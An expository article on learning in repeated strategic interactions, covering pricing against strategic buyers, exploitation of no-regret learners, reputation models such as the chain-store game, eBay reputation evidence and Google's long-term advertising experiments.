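For a buyer whose value never changes, Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by β = √T/(1 + √T) after each refusal, where T is the number of rounds, and leaves it unchanged after each purchase. With a million rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1%. A buyer who refuses once more gives up a whole purchase for a tiny discount on later ones.

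With a value of 0.8, a truthful buyer refuses 224 times before accepting. A strategic buyer with γ = 0.9 refuses only nine times more and then pays about 0.792 in every remaining round. The seller's strategic regret is about 7,900 out of a possible 800,000, well below the proven bound of

√T · (4vTγ + 2v ln(1/v)) + v,

which is about 32,400 here. With γ = 0.999, however, the buyer holds out until the price is about 0.40, and the seller loses half its potential revenue. The bound is sublinear only if the buyer's horizon grows more slowly than √T.

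If the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller learns little from a single refusal. A second algorithm divides time into phases of doubling length. In each phase it first offers every price on a finite list for a set number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie in the later part, because those answers don't affect future prices. A buyer who lies in the test rounds gives up good purchases, and gives up more of them when the tests are longer.

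In the opening example, if the seller lowered the price from 0.7 to 0.3 only after 16 refusals in a row, a buyer with a value of 0.8 and γ = 0.9 would do better to accept 0.7. A buyer with a value of 0.4 would still get the lower price, but only after 16 lost sales.

None of this is necessary if every buyer is new. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton founded the study of learning from posted prices in 2003. IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* describes their model as a seller facing a pool of buyers who each want at most one copy of an item, such as a song. Each new buyer works as a reset, because a buyer who refuses a good price cannot benefit from a lower one later. The seller can therefore take every answer at face value. If all buyers value the item equally, regret grows only as log log T. For randomly varying values, *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*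 (2018) reports that Kleinberg and Leighton achieved regret on the order of √(T log T) and showed that no algorithm can beat √T.

### Reacting late on purpose

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea of making manipulation unprofitable into a general method for Stackelberg games in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. In these games, a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader might be a seller that posts a price, or a security service that assigns its guards before an attacker picks a target. The leader plays the game repeatedly and tries to learn what the follower wants.

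Suppose the leader ignores each response until D rounds later. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the follower can gain at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

from influencing the leader. With a delay of

D = Tγ · ln(Tγ/ε), rounded up, where Tγ = 1/(1 − γ),

this gain is no more than ε. The follower will therefore never sacrifice more than ε in the current round to mislead the leader. Unlike mini-batching, the method does not require the counterpart to forget anything.

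In the opening example with γ = 0.9, a refusal costs the buyer 0.1 at once and saves 0.4 per round once the price falls. A delay of 36 rounds is enough to make refusing a loss. The general formula is more cautious because it covers every game with payoffs in this range:

| Follower's discount factor | Delay for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 rounds |
| 0.99 | 922 rounds |
| 0.999 | 11,513 rounds |

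The method therefore suits some markets much better than others. A firm that discounts money at 5% a year and orders once per working day has a discount factor of about 0.9998 per round, for which the formula gives a delay of about 65,600 working days, or more than 260 years. Advertisers can be far less patient, because an advertisement for a new film is almost worthless long after the film's release. They may also buy thousands of page views a day. An agent that waits 70 rounds before responding to any complaint will be hard to manipulate, but it may lose customers whose complaints are sincere.

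The simplest way to implement the delay is to rotate among D copies of a learning algorithm, so that each uses only every D-th round. This can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this increase in several cases by having the leader do something useful while it waits. For a buyer with a fixed value, their algorithm keeps an interval that must contain the value and tests the price in the middle. A buyer may still lie if the price is close enough to the value, so if the buyer accepts the first test price of 0.5, the algorithm concludes only that the value is at least 0.25. Between tests, it charges a price low enough that the buyer will accept. Each test shrinks the interval by a quarter, and the waits grow longer as the interval narrows.

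Strategic regret is then on the order of log T + Tγ log Tγ. The waiting adds to the cost of learning instead of multiplying it. Haghtalab and colleagues apply the method to four kinds of problem, with these rates of regret (leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors):

| Application | What the leader does | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Security games | protects n targets from an attacker with unknown preferences | n · (log T + Tγ) |
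| Pricing | sells to a buyer whose value varies randomly | √T + Tγ |
| Strategic classification | classifies people who alter their data to get a better result, using d features | Tγ^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4) |
| Finite games in general | chooses among a fixed number of actions | logarithmic in T, polynomial in Tγ and the number of actions |

These rates assume that the leader knows the follower's discount factor. Haghtalab and colleagues also give versions for security games and pricing that don't require it. These versions run several copies with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combine what the copies have learned.

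### A seller who exploits a learning buyer

In the examples so far, the seller learns and the buyer manipulates. Braverman, Mao and colleagues reverse the roles in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017). They cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Bing are consistent with low regret, and ask how much a seller can earn from a buyer known to bid this way.

Their seller exploits mean-based algorithms, which almost never choose an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. EXP3 and several other standard algorithms are mean-based. In their example, the buyer's value is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer learns separately what to bid at each value. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 would earn the seller 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

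Instead, the seller lets the buyer bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 0 buys nothing. A bid of 1 wins the good, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the other 600. Because the free rounds gave a bid of 1 such a good record, the buyer goes on making it when the good is no longer worth the price:

| Buyer's value | Gain from a free unit | Loss from a unit at price 1 | Buyer bids 1 until |
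|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | round 800 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | round 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | round 1,200 |

The seller earns 1 in each of rounds 601 to 800 and 1 in about half of the remaining 400 rounds, for a total of about 400. A seller that offers more possible bids, and times the free and expensive periods to match, can take almost the entire value of the goods, which is 600 here, without knowing how the buyer's value varies.

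This scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the good is worth. If the buyer never does so, the seller can still earn 350 by accepting only bids of 1/2 in the first third of the rounds and then also accepting 1/4. A buyer with a value of 1 keeps paying 1/2 because bidding 1/4 failed for so long that its total payoff never overtakes that of bidding 1/2.

Paying 1 for something worth 1/2 is less foolish than it looks because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, the buyer does not know the seller's plan. When the price jumps in round 601, the buyer cannot tell whether the increase is permanent or temporary.

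### Beating the Stackelberg value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis from sales to games in general. They call the manipulating player the optimizer. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most that the optimizer can earn per round by committing to a fixed mix of actions when the other player gives its best reply. Under mild conditions, an optimizer can secure almost this much from any learner with sublinear external regret, simply by using the same mix in every round. (This no longer holds with several learners. In an example by D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, two learners settle on an arrangement that suits them both but gives the optimizer 0 instead of 1.)

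The optimizer can sometimes earn more against a mean-based learner. Here is an example from Deng and colleagues, with a small payoff set to 0.02. The optimizer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. Otherwise, the optimizer cannot earn more than 0 on average.

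Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the best total so far:

- After 500 rounds, Left has a total of 10, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. The learner has been playing Left.
- Over the next ten rounds, Left loses its lead and the learner switches to Right.
- Middle is now the best reply, but it needs the other 490 rounds to make up for its bad record. The learner plays Right throughout, and the optimizer earns 2 each time.

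The optimizer ends with 980 points, almost 1 per round. The learner ends with 0, the most any fixed action would have earned against the same moves, so its external regret is zero.

### Learning rules that resist

The learner's mistake shows up if each of its actions has to stand comparison separately. Swap regret does this by asking how much the learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another:

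swap regret = Σ over actions b of max over b′ of Σ over rounds in which the learner played b of (payoff of b′ − payoff of b)

Like the formula for external regret, this one holds the other player's moves fixed. In the example, Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 490 rounds when the learner played Right, so swap regret is 490. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a learner with low swap regret collects fresh data for Right after switching to it. The old losses from Middle then no longer matter, and Middle soon looks better than Right.

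Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret is sublinear, no optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. When swap regret is low, each action the learner plays must be close to a best reply to the optimizer's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner plays it. The optimizer could therefore have earned about as much in those rounds by committing to that average behaviour, and no such commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.

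Developers can use a known construction to convert any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. According to Deng and colleagues, low external regret is already enough when the learner has only two actions or when the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. In the second case, an optimizer may still profit, but not by a fixed amount per round forever. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, work out the best sequence of moves against Hedge, a mean-based algorithm, in zero-sum games where each player has two actions. The sequence repeats itself except for a short stretch at the end.

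Low swap regret does not protect a learner with private information in the same way. The buyer in the first example from Braverman and colleagues had only two possible bids, yet the seller exploited it because the good's value to the buyer changed from round to round. Braverman and colleagues therefore give the buyer a different algorithm, which also avoids regret about not bidding as it would have if the good were worth less to it. In rounds where the good is worth 1/2, this buyer would notice that it would have done better by acting as it did when the good was worth 1/4, which was to stop after round 800. In the long run, the seller can do no better against such a buyer than charge the best fixed price. Hartline notes that games with private information, and games that unfold over several moves, require stronger conditions than low swap regret.

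The protection may also take effect slowly. In another of Hartline's examples, the Stackelberg value is 0, but the optimizer can earn 0.5 per round against a learner whose average swap regret is only 0.005 per round. This is because the learner's payoffs from its two actions differ by at most 0.01, while the optimizer's payoff depends heavily on which one the learner chooses.

Resisting exploitation doesn't preserve a good relationship either. The agent that always defects against a grim-trigger counterpart has zero swap regret and zero external regret. An agent that deals with both counterparts that hold grudges and counterparts that manipulate needs to keep its swap regret low and account for how they react.

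Recent papers address both sides of the problem. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) aims to design bidding algorithms that keep external regret low and also resist an auctioneer who changes the rules strategically, with any number of bidders. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) examines how advice from a machine-learning system could reduce the computation an optimizer needs to find a good strategy, which can be substantial.

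An optimizer also needs to know something about the learner. The scheme of Deng and colleagues works against any mean-based algorithm, but the optimizer must know the learner's payoffs. Guo and Mu assume that the opponent knows the exact algorithm, and suggest that an opponent who doesn't know it could try to identify it. Identifying it may be easy where many agents use the same software. Hartline notes that many online marketplaces offer algorithms as products to their participants, so a counterpart could try one out on its own account before playing against it.

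## A chain store and its rivals: how a track record becomes valuable

The buyer who refuses good prices builds a reputation at the seller's expense. A reputation can also benefit both sides, as when a reliable supplier gets larger orders and its customers get better service. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to explain why a firm would protect its record even when it loses money each time it does so. Their models also show what an agent risks when it experiments on counterparts that can see its record.

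### Why threats unravel from the end

A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and one potential rival lives in each. The rivals decide one after another whether to open a competing shop, and each can see how the store treated the earlier ones. If a rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, leave two of the payoffs open. With convenient values filled in, each town looks like this:

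| | Rival's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival opens, store shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival opens, store starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone reasons carefully, the store cannot frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few, even though common sense suggests that it should try. In the 20th and last town, the store has no later rivals to frighten, so it will share the market, and the rival will open. A price war in the 19th town therefore cannot change what happens in the 20th, so the store will share the market in the 19th town too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals open and the store shares every market.

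In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning." He thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people behave in such situations.

### A small doubt about the store

Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational but made the rivals unsure of the store's payoffs. The store is probably ordinary, with the payoffs in the table, but there is a small probability that it is tough, which means it gains from fighting and always fights. A tough store behaves like a commitment type, a player who takes the same action whatever happens.

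In the resulting equilibrium, a rival with n towns left to play, including its own, stays out if it thinks the store is tough with a probability above 0.5ⁿ. This threshold is tiny at the start and rises towards the end. Even a very small doubt therefore protects an ordinary store for most of the game:

| Prior probability that the store is tough | Rivals certain to stay out, of 20 | Ordinary store's expected total |
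|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 22 |
| 1% | 14 | 28 |
| 10% | 17 | 34 |

Suppose the prior is 10% and the first rival opens by mistake. A price war costs the store 1, but it keeps the next 16 rivals out, which is worth 32. If the store shares the market instead, it earns 0 and reveals that it is ordinary, and every later rival opens. Fighting is therefore worth 31 points more than sharing. The rivals can work this out too, so nobody opens in the first 17 towns. The store keeps its reputation without fighting a price war, and the rivals learn nothing about it.

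The 18th rival does open, because an ordinary store would now fight with probability only 1/3. The rival therefore faces a price war with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4 and expects to gain 0.1. If the store fights, the next rival raises its estimate that the store is tough from 10% to 0.1/0.4 = 25%. If the store shares, the last two rivals open.

In this equilibrium, the rivals take a single concession as proof that the store is ordinary, and no later price war changes their minds. A store that gave way to an early rival just to see what would happen would be in the same position as an agent that defects once against grim trigger. The threat also depends on the store's patience. With these payoffs, Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary store with a discount factor below 1/3 gives in to the first challenge.

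Paul Milgrom pointed out that an even smaller doubt is enough. Suppose every rival knows that the store is ordinary but isn't sure that the other rivals know it. Each then fears that the store will fight to impress the others. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation and Reputation*, make similar arguments using models with more institutional detail.

Fights cost more when both sides have a reputation to protect. If the store faces the same rival repeatedly, and the rival might be tough as well, each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first. Kreps and Wilson compare this to a game of chicken. Both sides may fight even when almost certain to lose money in the short run.

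### Too many equilibria

Selten's argument starts from the last town, so it needs a known last round. Without one, game theory allows almost any outcome. The folk theorem states that if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of average payoffs is possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The players sustain the pattern by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it, as in the grim-trigger calculation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria.

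The economist Michihiro Kandori extended this in 1992 to communities whose members keep changing partners. In one of his results, players know only their own experience. A player who has met a defector starts defecting against everyone, which makes their partners defect in turn. In a community of 16 that meets in random pairs, the number of defectors can double each round, so one defection could end all cooperation after four rounds. Fear of this can keep everyone cooperating, but a player who defected once as an experiment would hurt many people they had never met.

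In Kandori's other result, each player carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that new partners can see and that changes according to fixed rules. With these labels, a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if the players are patient. Strangers can use the label to punish only the offender, and the rules can restore the offender's good standing after a set number of rounds, which makes the community much safer for an agent that makes mistakes.

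### Six surprises

Repetition alone doesn't explain why customers would come to trust a firm with a good record. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with a firm that serves a new customer in each round. The firm chooses between high and low effort, while the customer chooses between a customised product and a standard one. The firm's payoff comes first:

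| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The customer prefers the customised product if high effort is more likely than not. Low effort always saves the firm 1 point in the current round. If the game is repeated forever and the firm is patient, its average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2. In the worst equilibrium, customers never trust the firm, and even after a hundred rounds of high effort they would have no reason to expect it in the next.

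A small doubt helps the firm here as well, by guaranteeing it a minimum payoff in every equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. The proof works by counting how often customers can be surprised, and Manea (2016) sets it out in a few lines in *Reputation*.

Suppose that customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm always makes a high effort. Let μ be their current belief in this commitment type and q the probability they give to high effort in the coming round. The commitment type makes a high effort for certain, so after seeing one, customers update their belief by Bayes' rule to

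new belief = μ / q.

A customer who orders the standard product must think that q is at most 1/2. If the firm then makes a high effort, the belief at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six doublings bring it to 64%, and a seventh would bring it to 128%, which is impossible. If the firm makes a high effort in every round, customers can therefore order the standard product at most six times. In general, the maximum is

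ln(prior) / ln(1/2), rounded down.

The worst case for the firm is that all six come at the start. It then earns 0 for six rounds and 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth

2 × 0.95⁶ / (1 − 0.95) = 29.4,

compared with 40 if customers had trusted the firm from the beginning. Per round, it comes to 2 × 0.735 = 1.47. An ordinary firm can always choose to behave like the commitment type, so no equilibrium can give it less.

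| Prior belief in the commitment type | Most surprises | Guarantee per round, γ = 0.95 | Guarantee per round, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1.26 | 1.83 |
| one in a million | 19 | 0.75 | 1.65 |

The guarantee of 0.75 in the last row is useless, because the firm can secure 1 per round by never making an effort. But as the discount factor approaches 1, the guarantee approaches 2 for any prior above zero. The most the firm could earn by publicly committing to one action is also 2, and Manea shows that a patient firm can get this in every equilibrium.

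### Reputations that fade

Customers in this example see exactly how much effort the firm made. Usually they see only the result, which also depends on luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when customers see only results, they will eventually find out that an ordinary firm is ordinary, so it cannot keep a false reputation forever. This holds if constant high effort is not an equilibrium of the single-round game.

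Suppose that high effort produces a good result 90% of the time and low effort 50% of the time. Customers are 99% sure that the firm always puts in high effort, and they think an ordinary firm would do so half the time. One bad result lowers their belief only from 99% to about 97%. They go on ordering the customised product, so an ordinary firm can save some effort and lose almost nothing. But it will be tempted to do this repeatedly, and the bad results will slowly add up until customers realise that it is an ordinary firm.

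A reputation can last forever when observation is perfect, because the first lapse would expose the firm and trigger a punishment. Noise reduces the consequences of each lapse, so the reputation doesn't last.

A temporary reputation can still be valuable. In this example, if customers know that the firm is ordinary, the formula in Cripps and colleagues gives a patient firm at most 1.75 per round in equilibrium. If there is a small chance that it is the commitment type, a sufficiently patient firm earns close to 2 per round on average, because the good rounds come first and earlier rounds count for more. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a permanent reputation needs a source of new uncertainty about the firm's type, such as a chance that the type changes over time.

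### An honest mechanic with no customers

A concern for reputation can also destroy a good relationship. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with a car mechanic. A car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one −2. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made but not whether the cars needed them.

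Without any doubt about the mechanic, everyone gets 1 per round. Now suppose that motorists see a 10% chance that the mechanic is a crook who always replaces the engine:

- An honest mechanic replaces half the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. After four in a row, the probability is 64%. Motorists will still come if they expect honest work from an honest mechanic, but a fifth replacement would raise the probability to 78% and drive them all away.
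- If the next car really needs an engine, the honest mechanic is tempted to do a tune-up instead. This is 3 points worse in the current round, but it proves that the mechanic isn't a crook. With a discount factor of 0.9, the business this saves is worth up to 9 points.
- Motorists can foresee this. A mechanic who will do a tune-up whatever the car needs is no use to them, so they already stay away after four replacements.
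- The temptation therefore arises after three replacements, then after two, and so on back to the first motorist.

A patient mechanic who is honest and willing to do what customers want still ends up earning almost nothing. Ely and Välimäki add that such losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-run goals, as a fleet owner who keeps coming back might.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) extends the problem to other kinds of expert advice, such as that of doctors and stockbrokers. The problem arises when customers can stay away and every action that would attract them might be mistaken for a sign of bad character. Letting motorists find out whether past repairs worked solves it only if this information is perfectly accurate. A high enough prior probability that the mechanic is always honest also solves it.

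Ely and colleagues also explain that the Fudenberg-Levine guarantee fails here because when a motorist stays away, later motorists can't see what the mechanic would have done. The six surprises were possible only because sceptical customers still bought the standard product and saw the firm's effort. If they had bought nothing, their belief would have stayed at 1% however long the firm waited.

Limiting what customers remember does little to help. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, finds that when motorists see only recent periods, a long memory still ruins the market. Bad signals keep some motorists away, others stay away because the first group did, and this continues after the original signals are forgotten. A short memory avoids this, but only because motorists then learn too little to change their decisions.

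Some evidence suggests that experts can be tempted to behave badly to improve their reputations. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, which gives garages a reason to pass cars that ought to fail. In *Doing Bad to Look Good*, a laboratory experiment by Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, people did not behave badly merely to improve their image, but some did when a better image would bring them higher earnings in later interactions.

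### What a record is worth on eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after each sale, and anyone can see a seller's score. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised field experiment on such a system. The researchers worked with a dealer in old postcards who had a net score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. The dealer prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under the established name and the other under one of seven new names without any ratings. The two sales were two weeks apart, with the same starting price and quality of service.

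Across 198 pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 19%. Some of the difference may be due to former customers. Counted lot by lot, past buyers who had left the dealer a rating made up 24% of bidders on the established name's lots and 11% on the new names' lots. The premium is still a rough measure of what a seller gives up by replacing an established name with a new one.

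In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested bad ratings by buying lots from three of the new sellers and leaving one or two complaints about each. Over 35 more pairs, the sellers with complaints sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complaints did not appear to lower prices either. A record affects behaviour only if counterparts look at it, and Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay displayed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click through to find out more.

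*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with a poor reputation were more likely to leave the site, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

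These figures are consistent with sellers taking less care once they have less reputation to protect. But the ratings were not randomly assigned, so the first negative rating may not have caused the whole fall. A seller whose business is in trouble for another reason may ship late, collect complaints and lose sales at the same time.

### The price of an early experiment

An agent that explores may try low effort to see whether customers notice. In the product-choice game with visible effort, a single low effort in round 1 proves that the agent is not the type that always makes a high effort. Customers might still trust it, as the folk theorem allows, but the agent is no longer guaranteed 29.4 points. In the worst equilibrium, it earns 1 point per round from then on, for a total of 20.

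An agent loses more by trying low effort after customers have come to trust it. In the worst case, it builds its reputation through six poor rounds. If it then tries low effort in round 7, it loses that reputation, earning 3 in that round and then perhaps only 1 in each later round. Valued from the start of the relationship, this comes to 16.2 points.

How much a lapse matters also depends on what kinds of agent customers think possible. Mailath and Samuelson mention a commitment type that makes a high effort with probability 2/3. Customers who thought a firm might be of this type would treat one lapse as evidence instead of proof, and would have good reason to keep ordering the customised product from such a firm. It would earn an average of 2.33 per round, more than a firm that never lapses. An agent that explores in a small, steady share of rounds could keep a reputation of this kind if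 its customers expect agents to make occasional mistakes.

When results are noisy, the best time to experiment changes. Suppose customers think an agent is equally likely to be reliable, giving good results 90% of the time, or careless, giving them 50% of the time. A bad result on the first job lowers their belief that it is reliable from 50% to 17%. If the same bad result follows ten good ones, the belief falls only from 99.7% to 98.6%.

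eBay's records for one day in February 1999, which Resnick and colleagues report, show a similar pattern. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller had none before, and 2.50% if the seller had exactly one. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, none of 658 sales did, whether or not the seller had one such rating already. An early failure predicts more trouble, while a single failure in a long record says very little.

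Learning algorithms usually explore most at the beginning, when they know least. When results are noisy, failures at this stage also damage the counterpart's trust the most. After a bad first job, the agent in the example needs three good results in a row to bring the belief back above 50%, and a customer who places no orders below that level will never see those results. Such an agent would do better to use methods it already knows for the first ten jobs and experiment later.

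## Google's advertising experiments: measuring users who learn

A firm with a single large customer can only guess how a run of poor service will change that customer's behaviour, but a firm with millions can find out by giving some of them poor service and comparing them with the rest. Google ran such experiments on its search users, who learn from the adverts they see whether the next one is likely to be worth a click.

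### What a short test misses

Internet companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test. They split users at random into two groups, show one group the current version (A) and the other the new version (B), and compare the results after a few days or weeks. If B earns 5% more, they launch it and expect to earn 5% more from then on. That expectation assumes a reset, because it treats users who have used B for a year as if it were still new to them.

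Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, distinguish the short-term effect, which a company observes during the test, from the long-term effect, which includes how users change their behaviour after the launch. Their subject is advert blindness, a decline in users' general willingness to click on adverts. The opposite change is called sightedness. Google's researchers break revenue into six factors:

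revenue = users × (tasks / user) × (queries / task) × (adverts / query) × (clicks / advert) × (cost / click)

Showing more adverts raises the fourth factor at once. Blindness lowers the fifth, but only gradually.

In an invented example, a search engine shows 10% more adverts per query. Clicks per advert immediately fall by 2%, so revenue rises by 7.8%. Over the following months, users learn to ignore adverts, and clicks per advert fall by a further 10%. This learned decline approaches its final level exponentially, with a time constant of 60 days.

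| Time since the change | Learned change in clicks per advert | Revenue compared with version A |
|---|---|---|
| first day | 0 | +7.8% |
| 14 days | −2.1% | +5.6% |
| 90 days | −7.8% | −0.6% |
| eventually | −10% | −3.0% |

A two-week test would show a healthy gain, but the change starts to lose money after about 77 days. Short tests can also err in the other direction. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which presents a method for estimating user learning, notes that measured effects sometimes grow and sometimes shrink over time.

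### Same version, different histories

Running the test for longer gives users time to learn, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that this effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect of the new version. The immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small variations can hide the effect of learning. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

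Their first addition was a post-period, in which both groups receive the same version after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference between them must come from their different histories. In the example, if everyone returns to version A after 90 days, the group that had B will at first click on 7.8% fewer adverts than the other group. The drawback is that researchers learn nothing until the treatment is over.

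The second addition provides results while the experiment is still running. Google identifies users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers. Each day, the researchers pick a new random set of cookies from a large pool that normally gets version A, and show those users version B for that day only. They compare these newcomers with the users who have had B all along. Both groups see the same version on the same day, so the immediate effect cancels out.

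The table continues the example on day 90. The last column shows the case where a seasonal event raises clicks by 5% on version B but not on A.

| | Normal conditions | Seasonal event |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate, version A | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Click rate, version B, newcomers | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| Click rate, version B, 90 days' exposure | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Long-exposed users compared with version A | −9.6% | −5.1% |
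| Long-exposed users compared with newcomers | −7.8% | −7.8% |

A researcher who compared B only with A might think that users had got over half their blindness. The comparison with newcomers doesn't move.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level, and exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted the data reasonably well. The size and direction of the final change depended on the quality of the adverts. With a common rate, researchers can forecast the final change before a study ends. In the example, 39% of the learning is complete after 30 days, so a measured decline of 3.9% by then would point to an eventual decline of 10%.

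These curves describe the whole population, so they can't show whether everyone becomes slightly less attentive or a few people stop looking at adverts altogether. The difference would matter to a firm trying to win back users' attention.

Another doubt is that the experiments track users by their cookies, and users whose cookies survive for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that they ran other checks, and that advert quality predicts the measured learning, which would be odd if the learning only reflected long-lived cookies.

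Munro, Jones and colleagues show a more serious limitation in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*. The comparison with daily newcomers is biased if the system personalises what it displays. Software that has recorded three months of a user's reactions to B may choose different adverts for that user than for a newcomer. The two groups then see different adverts, so the comparison mixes the effect of users' learning with the effect of personalisation. The same problem would arise with any agent that adapts to individual customers.

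### What Google changed

A long-term study typically took about three months of treatment, so Google could not run one for every proposed change. The researchers used their existing studies to build a model that predicts user learning from measurements available in a short test. The main predictors were the relevance of the adverts users had seen or clicked on and the quality of the pages behind them. Users became more willing to click on adverts after seeing good ones and less willing after seeing bad ones.

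Each study supplied only one data point, so Google had what Hohnhold and colleagues call "extremely small data". Several studies also tested similar changes, so a model could appear to predict a new result when it had already been fitted to a nearly identical one. The researchers therefore preferred simple, interpretable models. These worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page's visual design were much harder to predict.

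Google used the findings in two main ways. In 2011, it changed the auction that decides which adverts appear and in what order, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also reduced the number of adverts in mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

Google extended one of the mobile reductions to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. This created ten groups that had seen the same version for different lengths of time. Clicks per advert rose immediately in each group and then kept climbing. Past exposure to too many adverts had not made these users permanently blind to adverts, so in this respect they resemble a counterpart that forgives.

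It is less clear how the cut paid for itself. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, an analysis on the website Gwern.net, estimates from the published graph that clicks per advert rose by at most about 20%. With half as many adverts and 18% more clicks on each, total clicks per query would fall to 59% of their former level. The analysis infers that people must have searched perhaps 50–70% more. This inference is shaky because the graph covers one of several launches, while the 50% cut is the total for all of them. The calculation also assumes that the cost per click stayed constant, although advertisers competing for fewer places might bid more.

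Later Google research includes the user's memory in its auction model. According to PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift*, the model represents each user by a personal click rate that changes after every round depending on the adverts shown. The auction can then balance today's revenue against the user's future attention.

### Users who leave

Google's researchers found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each user brought to the search engine. They suspected the reason was Google's attention to quality, and noted that experiments on other sites had found effects on overall use.

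The music service Pandora is one example. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) describes an experiment that varied how many audio adverts listeners heard. According to the figures in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, it involved about 34 million people and ran for 21 months:

| Adverts per hour | Listening time at the end, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | +1.7% |
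| 3.6 (control) | 0 |
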